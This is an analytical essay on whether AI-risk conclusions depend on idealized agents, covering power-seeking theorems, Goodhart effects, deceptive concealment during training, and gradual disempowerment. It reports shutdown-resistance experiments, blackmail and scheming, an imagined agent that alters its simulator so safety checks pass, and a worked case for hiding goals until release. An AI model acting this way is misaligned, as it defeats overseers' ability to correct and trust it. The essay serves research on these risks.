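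Drexler also argues that competition gives firms little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, and that human oversight adds value to design work instead of merely slowing it down. Gwern's own arithmetic supports him here. If a board spends one week each quarter on strategy, replacing it with an instant decision would shorten the quarter's work by less than 8%, compared with half for the trading system. Better judgement would be a stronger reason than speed to give up control of such decisions, because a firm that kept its directors in charge would be at a competitive disadvantage if AI systems clearly chose better strategies.

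The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. Drexler accepts that competition may favour systems whose messages are appealing for bad reasons, that services could make dangerous agents easier to build, and that people need to study how to stop a collection of services from behaving like an agent. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later statement in which he says he takes it for granted that concerns about agents are important. Gwern grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, although he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

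The systems AI companies are building support Gwern's economic argument. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies a book on AI risk, says the companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. But users want a system that acts on their behalf without asking about every step, not one that keeps its own goals after the job is done or won't stop when told. Competition should therefore favour systems that work independently within a task and select against those that resist their owners, at least where owners can see the resistance.

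In Anthropic's office shop, an AI agent ran the business itself, as Gwern would predict, but Anthropic credits part of the agent's later improvement to compulsory price checks. The successful version had more rules to follow than the failed one, which makes it closer to a bounded service than to the independent maximizer of the older arguments. However, one small shop can't show what most firms will choose.

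Customers can also reward behaviour they would reject if they saw it. If a firm compared the models in Andon Labs' simulated vending business by bank balance, it would choose the one that made up bids from suppliers. Alchian remarked that moving the petrol to another road would change which travellers get through. Similarly, a law that made owners pay for their agents' false bids would change which agents are profitable, but only if the people who received the bids could find out they were false.

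## Does power-seeking still follow if the agent is not optimal?

An AI system can be useful enough for firms to adopt and still be inconsistent, biased and far from optimal. Omohundro's example of a chess robot suggests that even such a system might resist shutdown, but it covers only one robot with one goal. Alexander Turner set out to prove what most goals would favour. His first theorems applied only to optimal agents, but a later one did not require optimality.

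### Optimal agents and the off switch

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents in a Markov decision process, a simplified world of states and actions like the one in the world-model theorem. A reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy collects the highest possible total reward, with rewards discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay.

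They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state *s*,

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

where R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, V\*(*s*) is the most total reward the agent can collect from there, and the average runs over a range of possible reward functions. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves out the reward that the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

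If the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, permanent shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get that state's reward, which averages 1/2. A state in which the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, because the better of two such rewards averages 2/3.

Suppose one action shuts the agent down for good and another takes it into a room with several states. Take any reward function and shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way. The main results show that if the room offers a copy of everything shutdown offers, with the states relabelled, then at least as many shuffles make entering the room optimal as make shutting down optimal. In this sense, "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. The tendency disappears in an agent that cares only about its next state, because the number of exits from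 a room doesn't affect the room's value to that agent.

### Choosing badly from the same menu

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, removed the requirement of optimality. A small example shows why they could.

Suppose a system can bring about any one of four outcomes. One requires it to shut down and the other three require it to stay on. Its goal gives the outcomes utilities of 10, 6, 3 and 0, but we don't know which outcome gets which number, so there are 24 possible assignments. The system chooses by a fixed rule that depends only on the utilities.

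Across the 24 assignments, shutdown has each of the four utilities exactly six times. If the rule picks the outcome worth 10 with probability *p*₁, the one worth 6 with probability *p*₂, and so on, then its average chance of shutting down is

(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₄)/4 = 1/4

because the four probabilities add up to 1. Any such rule therefore picks a staying-on outcome three times in four on average. The first four number columns of the table give the chance that the system shuts down, depending on how much shutdown is worth to it. The last two count the assignments that make each result more likely than the other.

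| Rule | Worth 10 | Worth 6 | Worth 3 | Worth 0 | Average | Staying on likelier | Shutdown likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 18 | 6 |
| Take the worst | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 25% | 18 | 6 |
| Noisy choice: probability proportional to e^(utility/5) | 55% | 25% | 13% | 7% | 25% | 18 | 6 |
| Draw two at random, repeats allowed, and take the better | 44% | 31% | 19% | 6% | 25% | 24 | 0 |
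| Satisfice: pick at random among outcomes worth at least 5 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 12 | 0 |
| Ignore the utilities and pick at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 24 | 0 |

The rule that takes the worst outcome behaves exactly like an optimal agent whose utilities have the opposite sign, so the random rule is better evidence that optimality doesn't cause the pattern. The three-quarters figure comes from having three ways to stay on and one way to shut down, and from treating every assignment of utilities equally.

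### What the published theorem counts

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem is about counts like those in the last two columns, not the average. It applies to any decision rule with a setting that someone can rearrange, such as a utility function. The rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if every setting that makes A more likely than B has rearrangements that make B more likely than A. Suppose each of those settings has *n* such rearrangements and no two settings share any. Then, among all the rearrangements of any setting, those that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least *n* to one.

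The proof works by counting. In the example, when shutdown is worth 10, the system that takes the best outcome shuts down. Swapping that 10 with the utility of any of the other three outcomes makes it stay on. Each of the six assignments that favour shutdown therefore yields three that don't, which gives the 18 in the table.

The theorem allows ties. The satisficer never favours shutdown, but it favours staying on in only half of the assignments and is evenly split in the rest. The theorem also doesn't measure how strongly a rule favours an option, so a 51% chance of staying on counts as much as certainty.

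In other respects the theorem covers more than the example. Turner and Tadepalli prove it for options with uncertain outcomes and for any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities. Such rules include all those in the table and quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of the options. They also confirm a conjecture from the earlier paper, roughly that if going right offers 500 times as many options as going left, going right is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions.

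The theorem doesn't cover a rule that shuts down whatever its goal, because no rearrangement of the goal changes what the rule does. If developers managed to train a system to accept shutdown regardless of its task, the theorem wouldn't cover that system either.

### Where competence comes back in

Every rule in the table assumes that the system can bring about whichever outcome it picks. Turner and Tadepalli point out that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. Their random rule is like the second, which takes a competent driver. If a system can't stay on against its operators' wishes, then the outcomes in which it stays on aren't available to it once they decide to switch it off.

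Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which the player starts in a room full of traps. Far more screens are possible outside that room than inside it, so leaving is the better choice for most goals about what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. But DQN, an older learning algorithm, explores too poorly to find the way out, and no reward for collecting items can redirect it to the other rooms. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores much better, and rewards probably can redirect it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become easier to redirect as they improve, since a method is useful partly because developers can apply it to many tasks. In their view, the agents of 2022 posed no danger from power-seeking only because they couldn't learn such complicated plans.

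The argument therefore assumes, in place of optimality, that the agent can reach outcomes that other people are trying to prevent. How much ability this takes depends on those people. Outlasting one inattentive operator is much easier than outlasting a security team that controls the building's power supply. The defenders' reply holds up well here, because the system only has to outdo its opponents, which it can do while making plenty of mistakes.

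### Does training shuffle goals?

The example counted all 24 assignments equally, but developers don't choose goals at random. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this objection in detail in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), having already criticised such theorems in a working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He imagines meeting an old lady whom he could help across the street, rob, blackmail or murder, options he values at 1, −100, −150 and −500. In 18 of the 24 possible arrangements of these values, a crime is his best option. Nobody would conclude that he had a three-in-four chance of becoming a criminal, because the values he was brought up with weren't chosen at random. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the proportion without making him any more dangerous.

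The count also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland had 30 states in the four-outcome example, agents following the rules in the table would enter it 30 times in 33 on average, or 91% of the time. If such counts predict behaviour, developers could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same, the number of states each option leads to doesn't predict what it will do.

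A defender of the argument can answer that useful goals concern the outside world. A system that runs a factory has reason to care which products come out, but not how it counts sheep. That seems right, but it is a claim about which goals training produces, so symmetry alone is no longer enough to support the conclusion.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to bring training into the theory by considering all the goals compatible with an agent's training. According to Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026), they argue formally that an agent that learns one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Clark notes that this result comes from analysis, not an experiment, and that it assumes the agent learns such a goal.

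In the four-outcome example, the effect of training depends on how many of the staying-on outcomes it covers. Suppose the system takes the best outcome, and developers have trained it to prefer shutdown to one of the three staying-on outcomes. Only 12 of the 24 assignments fit that training, and shutdown is best in 6 of them, so the system shuts down in 50% of the remaining assignments, up from 25% without the training. If developers also train it to prefer shutdown to a second outcome, 8 assignments remain and the proportion is 75%. But if there were 1,000 staying-on outcomes, training on three of them would raise the proportion to only 0.4%.

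This calculation assumes that training on some outcomes doesn't affect how the system values the rest, but in real training it does. A network that has learned to accept shutdown in thousands of situations will probably accept it in many others, though nobody can yet say which. Thorstad expects more capable systems with broader training to misapply their goals in fewer situations.

He supports this partly by asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that it knew what people would object to, but weak evidence about what it would do. Turner (2022) had already replied to such arguments in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, saying that an AI could know what we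 wanted and still not do it.

Turner has grown more cautious about his theorems. In his dissertation, he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He also put the chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70%, unless the field changed course. In a paper from the same year, he and Tadepalli warned that the results don't prove that anyone will build such agents. Turner has since called optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment, agreeing with a critic who had told him so. He still thinks the theorems are informative about goals that a system represents internally and uses to plan, but applying them would require showing that training produces such goals and how those goals vary.

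### How much power, and for what?

A system might prefer to stay on but want very little else. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the claims that many intelligent agents will pursue it and that they will pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. An argument for catastrophe requires systems with no competing concern strong enough to stop them from seeking that much power.

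Turner's formal definition of power doesn't imply that an agent gains power at the expense of others. An agent gains power in this sense whenever it becomes better able to achieve its goals, which could be to help people, save the whales or drink green tea. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that the instrumental reasons are weaker than people suppose. According to Clark, Gallow finds that an agent with randomly selected desires is biased towards preserving those desires and towards choices that leave it more choices later, but neither is guaranteed. Gallow concludes that we shouldn't give better than even odds that the agent will promote its own survival. Thorstad also cites Gallow's point that disempowering humans could close off options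 for the agent, for example by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

Clark replies to Gallow that the case for self-preservation doesn't depend on random desires. Any goal that requires the agent to keep running for a time gives it the same reason to stay plugged in as the chess robot. The objections about shuffled goals don't defeat this reason, because it starts from a particular goal.

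But Clark concedes that the argument establishes an incentive without showing how strong it is, and so doesn't predict that the agent will act on it. It also leaves open how the agent would act, since an agent could make people less likely to override it by complying with them, becoming indispensable, influencing them or removing them. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that expects its operators to correct its mistakes and values the correction. Clark's formal version also doesn't cover agents with incomplete preferences, which Thornley has proposed building so that they will accept shutdown.

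### The dispute over Amodei's essay

Whether an agent with an incentive to seek power will act on it became a wider debate in January 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He accepts that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, but he disputes the argument that training will inevitably make it choose to. According to that argument, developers train a model on many different tasks, gaining power helps with nearly all of them, and the model therefore learns to seek power in any situation.

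Amodei objects that the argument for power-seeking implicitly assumes a model with one narrow goal, pursued by whatever means work best. He says Anthropic's researchers have found that models are much more complicated. Models pick up many humanlike motivations, or "personas", from the text they learn from. Later training seems mostly to select among these, and it can teach a model how to carry out a task as well as what to achieve.

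He calls misalignment a real risk with a measurable probability, but he rejects the idea that it is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles". He doesn't claim that it is improbable, only that nobody can establish a high probability by reasoning about incentives alone.

The version of the risk that worries him doesn't depend on an ideal agent or a theorem. Models develop many strange behaviours, some of which will be persistent and coherent, and some destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, decide that it is in a video game that it wins by defeating every other player, or have a power-hungry personality.

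Amodei reports that AI systems have already shown deception, blackmail, scheming and cheating on software tasks. These observations show that a trained model can act dangerously unprompted, but not why it does so. A model that blackmails someone in a test might be working out how to reach its goal, or it might be acting out a familiar plot. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by varying whether blackmail would help the model. A model that reasons from its goal should stop when blackmail is useless, while one that follows a plot might continue. Clark considers it an open question whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as undesirable at all.

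One critic of the essay answered that instrumental convergence is a fact about which plans work, not a theory about the psychology of current models, and that it appears in markets, games and biology regardless of how the competitors work internally. On this view, a system that doesn't converge on such plans will be too weak for the hardest tasks, or somebody else will build a stronger one that does.

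A defender of Amodei replied that a system can understand an incentive without acting on it. A programming agent might see that taking over the world would raise the odds of finishing its software, but just write the code because training shaped it to do that. Human experts also mostly do what long practice has taught them, but people had to work backwards from the goal to reach the Moon.

The critic is right that a plan's usefulness doesn't depend on a model's personality, but training affects whether a system looks for such a plan. The prediction that somebody will build a stronger system is about people and competition, and no power-seeking theorem supports it. The two views differ most over long projects in unfamiliar situations, where a system has few trained habits to rely on and has to compare plans by their results.

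## Which other risk conclusions need an ideal agent, and which do not?

Writers on AI risk have used the ideal agent to support other conclusions besides the prediction that it will seek power. They have argued that advanced systems will cause harm by pursuing a flawed measure of what people want, and that they will hide their intentions, resist correction, protect their goals from change and cooperate with each other against humans. Some of these conclusions hold for quite ordinary systems, while others depend heavily on the agent being ideal.

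### Pursuing a flawed measure

Developers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they train systems on a proxy, a measurable stand-in. One common proxy is a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people will prefer. According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

Suppose a system scores each of its options with a proxy that equals the option's true value plus an error. The value and the error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system considers some number of options and picks the one with the highest score.

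| Options examined | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value | Expected true value if the system could see it directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

On average, half of the winning score is error, so anyone who takes the score at face value should expect to be disappointed. The disappointment grows as the system searches harder. Choosing among only ten options is enough to produce this effect, so this version of the argument requires very little optimization. But the true value of the chosen option also keeps rising, so the result is far from catastrophic.

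The result changes if the error is occasionally enormous. A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values much more often than a bell curve does. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of the true value and has a much heavier tail than the true value does, very strict selection by score brings the expected true value back to average. The next table gives the expected true value of an option picked at random from the highest-scoring ones when the error exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*² for every *x* above 1.

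| Share of options accepted | Bell-curve error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.01% | 2.8 | 0.02 |

With the heavy-tailed error, only about one option in 10,000 scores above 100. Such an option's true value is almost certainly nowhere near 100, so its score mostly reflects the error and is almost no evidence of its value. This can happen even if the system doesn't maximize anything. Kwa and colleagues note that the same mathematics could describe a satisficer that picks at random among acceptable options. In this example, a satisficer that accepts the top 1% already loses most of the benefit.

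*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which too much optimization is useless but no worse than choosing at random, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Harm becomes more likely when the things that raise the score also lower the true value. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an imagined coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is scored on a proxy that counts power cuts and passed safety simulations. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The grid looks more reliable until it fails badly. An agent would need to understand the software to do this, but it wouldn't need to be optimal.

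The evidence from real reward models is mixed. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones and found scores that looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. Yet in experiments that Clark describes, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) optimized systems increasingly hard against one reward model and used another to stand in for true performance. The second model's score peaked and then fell while the first's kept rising. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error and the true value aren't independent in practice. A plausible reason, given in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), is that strong optimization pushes a system towards kinds of answers that the reward model rarely saw in training, where superficial features dominate the score.

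Developers usually penalize a system for straying far from its original behaviour. This may not help if the error in its score is heavy-tailed. For example, a system that behaves normally except for one answer in a million, which scores ten million, raises its average score by ten points while hardly changing its behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that such systems can exist but don't claim that training would usually find them.

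Marklund and colleagues also prove a theorem about catastrophe, which they define as performance below a threshold that random behaviour would meet. Their agent knows its environment and chooses whatever maximizes the proxy. Under their conditions, it ends in catastrophe unless the proxy contains enough information about what people want. In a simplified version, suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being within the agent's reach. The proxy must then carry at least 4 million bits for the agent to reach a safe outcome at least half the time.

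That is only half a megabyte, but Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be millions or billions of terabytes, partly because describing a single outcome in full might take terabytes. But if many outcomes are safe, picking out one of them takes far less information than describing it in full. The theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is safe reveals nothing about the others, or at least nothing about those outside its cluster. It depends on the agent being very capable, too, because Marklund and colleagues also prove that a suitable proxy with very little information can still do some good if something limits how hard the agent optimizes it.

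### Hiding intentions and finding flaws

A system can be misled by a flawed measure without knowing that anyone is watching, but to conceal something, it must know that it is being watched and care about what happens later. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a system whose goal extends beyond its training. If it knows that developers will modify it when it misbehaves, it has a reason to behave as they want until training ends.

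A system with a lasting goal can reason quite badly and still decide to hide that goal by behaving well until release. Suppose it values pursuing its goal after release at 100. Behaving well gives it a 90% chance of reaching release unmodified, while misbehaving now would gain it 5 but cut that chance to 40%. Behaving well is then worth 90 and misbehaving 45. Even if it mistook the 40% for 80%, misbehaving would seem worth only 85, so it would still hide. The doubtful premise is that the system has a lasting goal at all, which no theorem about capable agents establishes.

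Successfully deceiving overseers is much harder than deciding to deceive them. Arbital similarly argues that a system needs only a basic ability to model other agents to foresee that its programmers may get in its way, but needs a realistic model of human psychology to work out which results they expect and then produce them. Even a system that rarely misses a trap will probably miss one if overseers set enough of them, so the claim that they will never catch it requires the system to be close to efficient relative to them.

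The prediction that a system will find any flaw a human could find requires the same property, which KataGo lacked despite its superhuman skill. Arbital describes efficiency relative to human civilization as sufficient but not necessary for using any tactic that humans can think of. This is clearly right for tactics that people have already written down, since a system can learn every hacking technique in a manual by reading it. But no manual describes a flaw that an engineer would notice tomorrow in code she wrote today, so the system would have to find that flaw itself.

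### Resisting correction

Some existing models interfere with their own shutdown, so the behaviour doesn't require an ideal agent. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, found a way to carry on between 88% and 95% of the time.

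An instruction to comply with shutdown cut resistance to 2% or less in o3 and GPT-5, though Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over all others brought its rate down to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Thorstad concludes that the experiment, which involved one harmless task, provides little evidence about what a system would do if its actions threatened a catastrophe. That seems fair, but the experiment does show that a system can resist shutdown because it persists with a task when it should stop, without any plan to survive.

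Thorstad makes a similar criticism of a theorem by Thornley about agents that can influence their own shutdown button. The theorem assumes transitive preferences, planning that works backwards from future choices, and indifference to tampering with the button for its own sake, but not complete preferences. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what would happen if it stayed on will reliably prevent the button from being pressed. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down can change what an agent prefers. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but prefers to drop it once he tells it to. A request is also evidence that carrying on may do harm, which matters to any agent that cares about harm.

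An agent's goals matter more than its rationality in determining whether it tries to prolong its own operation. Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose work Thorstad discusses, trained agents to collect coins in a small grid where pressing a button made the game longer. The agents became close to optimal at collecting coins in a game of any given length, but they chose the length almost at random and so had no tendency to prolong their own operation. Thorstad objects that this makes them perform worse, because they keep choosing short games even when a long one offers far more coins. Developers under commercial pressure might not accept the lower performance.

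### Keeping the same goals

Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* illustrates goal preservation with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses the pill because he can foresee the murders and objects to them now. By the same logic, a paperclip maximizer would refuse any change that would make it stop wanting paperclips.

Gandhi was not an ideal agent, so ordinary foresight is enough to refuse a change whose effects are this obvious. Arguments about AI often need a stronger claim, that a system will keep its goal fixed while it learns, rewrites itself and builds successors. To do that, it must recognize subtle changes as well as obvious ones. If each revision has a 3% chance of shifting the goal without the system noticing, the goal has about a 30% chance of staying the same through 40 revisions. The system must also judge changes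 to itself by its current goal, as it judges everything else it does. People often fail to do this when they take up careers or have children knowing that the experience will change what they care about.

Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. Once an agent drops a goal, it no longer has that goal, so it never fails to pursue a goal it has at the time. This may show that dropping a goal isn't irrational. It doesn't show that planners will drop their goals freely, because a planner still has the goal when it decides whether to drop it. Gandhi, offered a pill that would make him want to kill people, has a reason to refuse before he takes it.

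Some theorists connect stable goals with expected utility more directly. A reflectively stable agent is one that wouldn't choose to change how it makes decisions. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* presents its title claim as a theorem. Even if the theorem is correct, somebody still has to show that training produces such agents. Early tests in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) gave evidence against this, because larger and more capable language models had less stable preferences, though models have changed a lot since then.

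### Cooperation through shared decision theory

Suppose two AI systems can each keep or break an agreement. If both keep it, each gets 3, and if both break it, each gets 1. If only one breaks it, that system gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each system gets more by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does, so under standard game theory two ideal agents who meet only once will both break it.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in the 1980s that players who know they reason alike should cooperate, because each can expect the other to reach the same decision. Yudkowsky and others later applied this to AI systems that know each other's code. If the systems choose alike with probability *c*, keeping the agreement is worth 3*c* and breaking it is worth *c* + 5(1 − *c*). Keeping it is better when *c* is above 5/7, or about 71%, so the systems don't have to be identical.

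The systems do have to accept this way of reasoning, though, which the standard theory rejects because one system's choice doesn't cause the other's. Each system also needs good grounds for believing that the other will choose as it does. It can't get them just by reading the other's code if that code is a huge neural network whose behaviour nobody can work out from its weights. Copies of one model might come close to having such grounds, but systems from rival companies would have far less reason for confidence.

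This argument depends heavily on idealization, but AI systems could cooperate for more ordinary reasons. Two copies with the same goal for the world have no conflict, and systems that deal with each other repeatedly can punish cheating, as human traders do. A developer who uses one AI system to monitor another therefore can't rule out collusion just by showing that neither system uses Hofstadter's reasoning.

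### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system seeking power. Economies and states serve people's interests partly because they need people's work. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, people lose their wages, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Firms that keep humans in charge lose business to firms that don't. The successful firms can then use their wealth to push laws and public opinion towards further automation.

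People might not notice at first that they are losing economic influence. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while the income that humans control grows from 100 to 200. Everyone could be twice as rich, but humans would direct a fifth of the spending instead of all of it. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their more extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

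Every AI system in this argument could do exactly what its owner asks. None needs a consistent utility function or a lasting goal, and a system could replace a worker because it was cheaper, even if it did the job slightly worse. But the argument depends on AI that can replace people in nearly every kind of work, including decision-making, since people displaced from one job could otherwise move to another.

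The weakest part of the argument is its account of how people would respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens disempowerment but omit feedback that would slow it, such as protest, political conflict and changes of attitude. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect economic pressure to wear it down. Studying how rational AI systems are can't settle this disagreement, because the outcome depends on how voters, workers and governments respond.

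### The conclusions compared

| Conclusion | Property the original argument used | Weakest sufficient property | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flawed proxy promises more than it delivers | Maximizing the proxy | Any selection by an imperfect score | Survives easily |
| Pursuing a flawed proxy ends in catastrophe | Maximizing the proxy | Enough search to find options that score well and do great harm | Needs strong optimization or special conditions |
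| A system tries to hide its intentions | Rational planning for a goal beyond training | A lasting goal, rough planning and basic knowledge of its overseers | Survives if training produces such a goal |
| A system finds any flaw a human could find | Optimality or efficiency | Efficiency relative to those humans | Needs efficiency, which superhuman skill doesn't guarantee |
| A system resists correction | Maximizing expected utility | A motive or trained habit of carrying on that outweighs compliance | Survives for some systems, depending on their goals |
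| A system refuses an obvious change to its goals | Maximizing a fixed utility function | Ordinary foresight, and judging the change by present goals | Survives |
| A system keeps its goals fixed indefinitely | Maximizing a fixed utility function | Reliable knowledge and control of its own changes | Leans heavily on idealization |
| AI systems cooperate through shared decision theory | Ideal reasoners that know each other's reasoning | The same non-standard reasoning and good evidence of a match | Leans heavily on idealization, though ordinary cooperation doesn't |
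| Humans gradually lose influence | AI that outcompetes people in most roles | The same, plus too little human resistance | Never needed an ideal agent |

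## Where does greater intelligence give a decisive advantage, and over whom?

An AI system has to outperform particular people at particular tasks to deceive its overseers, find flaws before engineers do or take over people's jobs. It can do so by a wide margin only if the best human performance is far below what is possible. Even a wide margin gives the system little power if its opponents can compensate with numbers or tools. Sceptics doubt that AI systems will have such an advantage at the tasks that matter most.

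### How much room is there above human performance?

Tic-tac-toe leaves no room for improvement on good human play. Forks leave very little, since Grace suggests in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that they are already about 95% as good as they can be. Arithmetic leaves enormous room for improvement, because people can keep only a few digits in their heads. So does any task where thinking takes up most of the time and finishing in half the time is worth twice as much. Thinking faster would speed up medical research less, because clinical trials take years however fast the researchers think.

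Some tasks lack headroom because they are too hard for anyone. The weather is chaotic, so small errors in measuring today's conditions grow rapidly over the course of a forecast. If the error doubles every two days, measuring twice as precisely extends a useful forecast by two days, and measuring a thousand times as precisely extends it by only twenty. Grace therefore thinks AI probably can't predict the weather much further ahead than humans can.

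But an agent can often control a system without being able to predict its behavior. Nobody can calculate where a pinball will be after twenty bounces, yet a skilled player keeps it in play far longer than a beginner by correcting its path whenever it reaches the flippers. Similarly, a company that can revise its plans every week doesn't need a ten-year forecast, provided it can recover from its mistakes.

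Sotala points out in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that limits on prediction don't imply that humans are near them. He draws on research showing that people become experts only where practice brings good feedback. One study he cites lists weather forecasters and chess masters among the professions that perform well, and intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and parole officers among those that perform badly. The second group may perform badly because outcomes in their fields are mostly luck, in which case AI would do no better, or because they get too little feedback to learn from, in which case a system with more practice might do much better.

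AI forecasters can already practise in a way that humans can't. As Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) explains, developers can wipe a system's memory, give it only the information available before some past event, and see how different instructions would have changed its forecast. The article also cites evidence that most people forecast far less well than is possible. The best human forecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

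A small improvement in accuracy can also be worth more than it looks. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for films. The remaining error may come from luck that no forecaster could predict, though the author leans about 70–30 against this. He notes that the percentages refer to root-mean-square error, which measures how far forecasts typically miss, not how often they are right.

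Suppose the home team has a 60% chance of winning in half of the matches and a 40% chance in the other half. A model that always predicts 50% has an error of 0.5 by this measure. A model that predicts the true chance for every match has an error of 0.49, which is only 2% lower, and nobody could do better without knowing the results in advance. Yet someone who knew the true chances and could bet at even odds would earn an average of 20 cents on every dollar staked.

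### Better than one person or better than a society?

Grace shares Carlsmith's doubt that humans' power over other species comes mainly from individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might work all day for a pot of water, while a person of average intelligence today can order drinks from another continent. The modern person benefits from accumulated knowledge and from trade and cooperation with other people.

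On this view, an AI system somewhat smarter than any human would mostly use the same technology as everyone else. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann.

This is a good argument about a single system, but developers can run many copies. Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of a system that works as well as a good engineer, ten times as fast, day and night. In a week, they do as much work as about 4 million engineers with 40-hour weeks. Grace accepts that enough AI labour could take over the world, and guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing society's knowledge and at coordinating. But she thinks people may own the systems, choose most of their work and keep the proceeds. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that existing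 work already answers her objections or that a slightly different argument for AI risk avoids them. An argument about many copies, instead of a single highly intelligent system, is one such variation.

People can use AI too, so the human performance that an AI agent has to beat rises as AI improves. An AI agent that made pictures would be much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022 using the AI tools available then. Grace thinks a built-in ability is most useful, compared with a separate tool, for quick and frequent tasks. Someone who multiplies well in her head can use the skill every time she buys groceries, but when she buys a house, doing without a calculator saves her a trivial amount of time.

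The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI, except in fields such as chess, where a person paired with a program can hardly do better than follow its advice.

The comparison favours humans only if people can trust their tools. If an AI system attacks a bank's computers and only another AI system can respond in time, the bank's staff do little more than decide to rely on the second system. They may be unable to tell whether it is working as intended.

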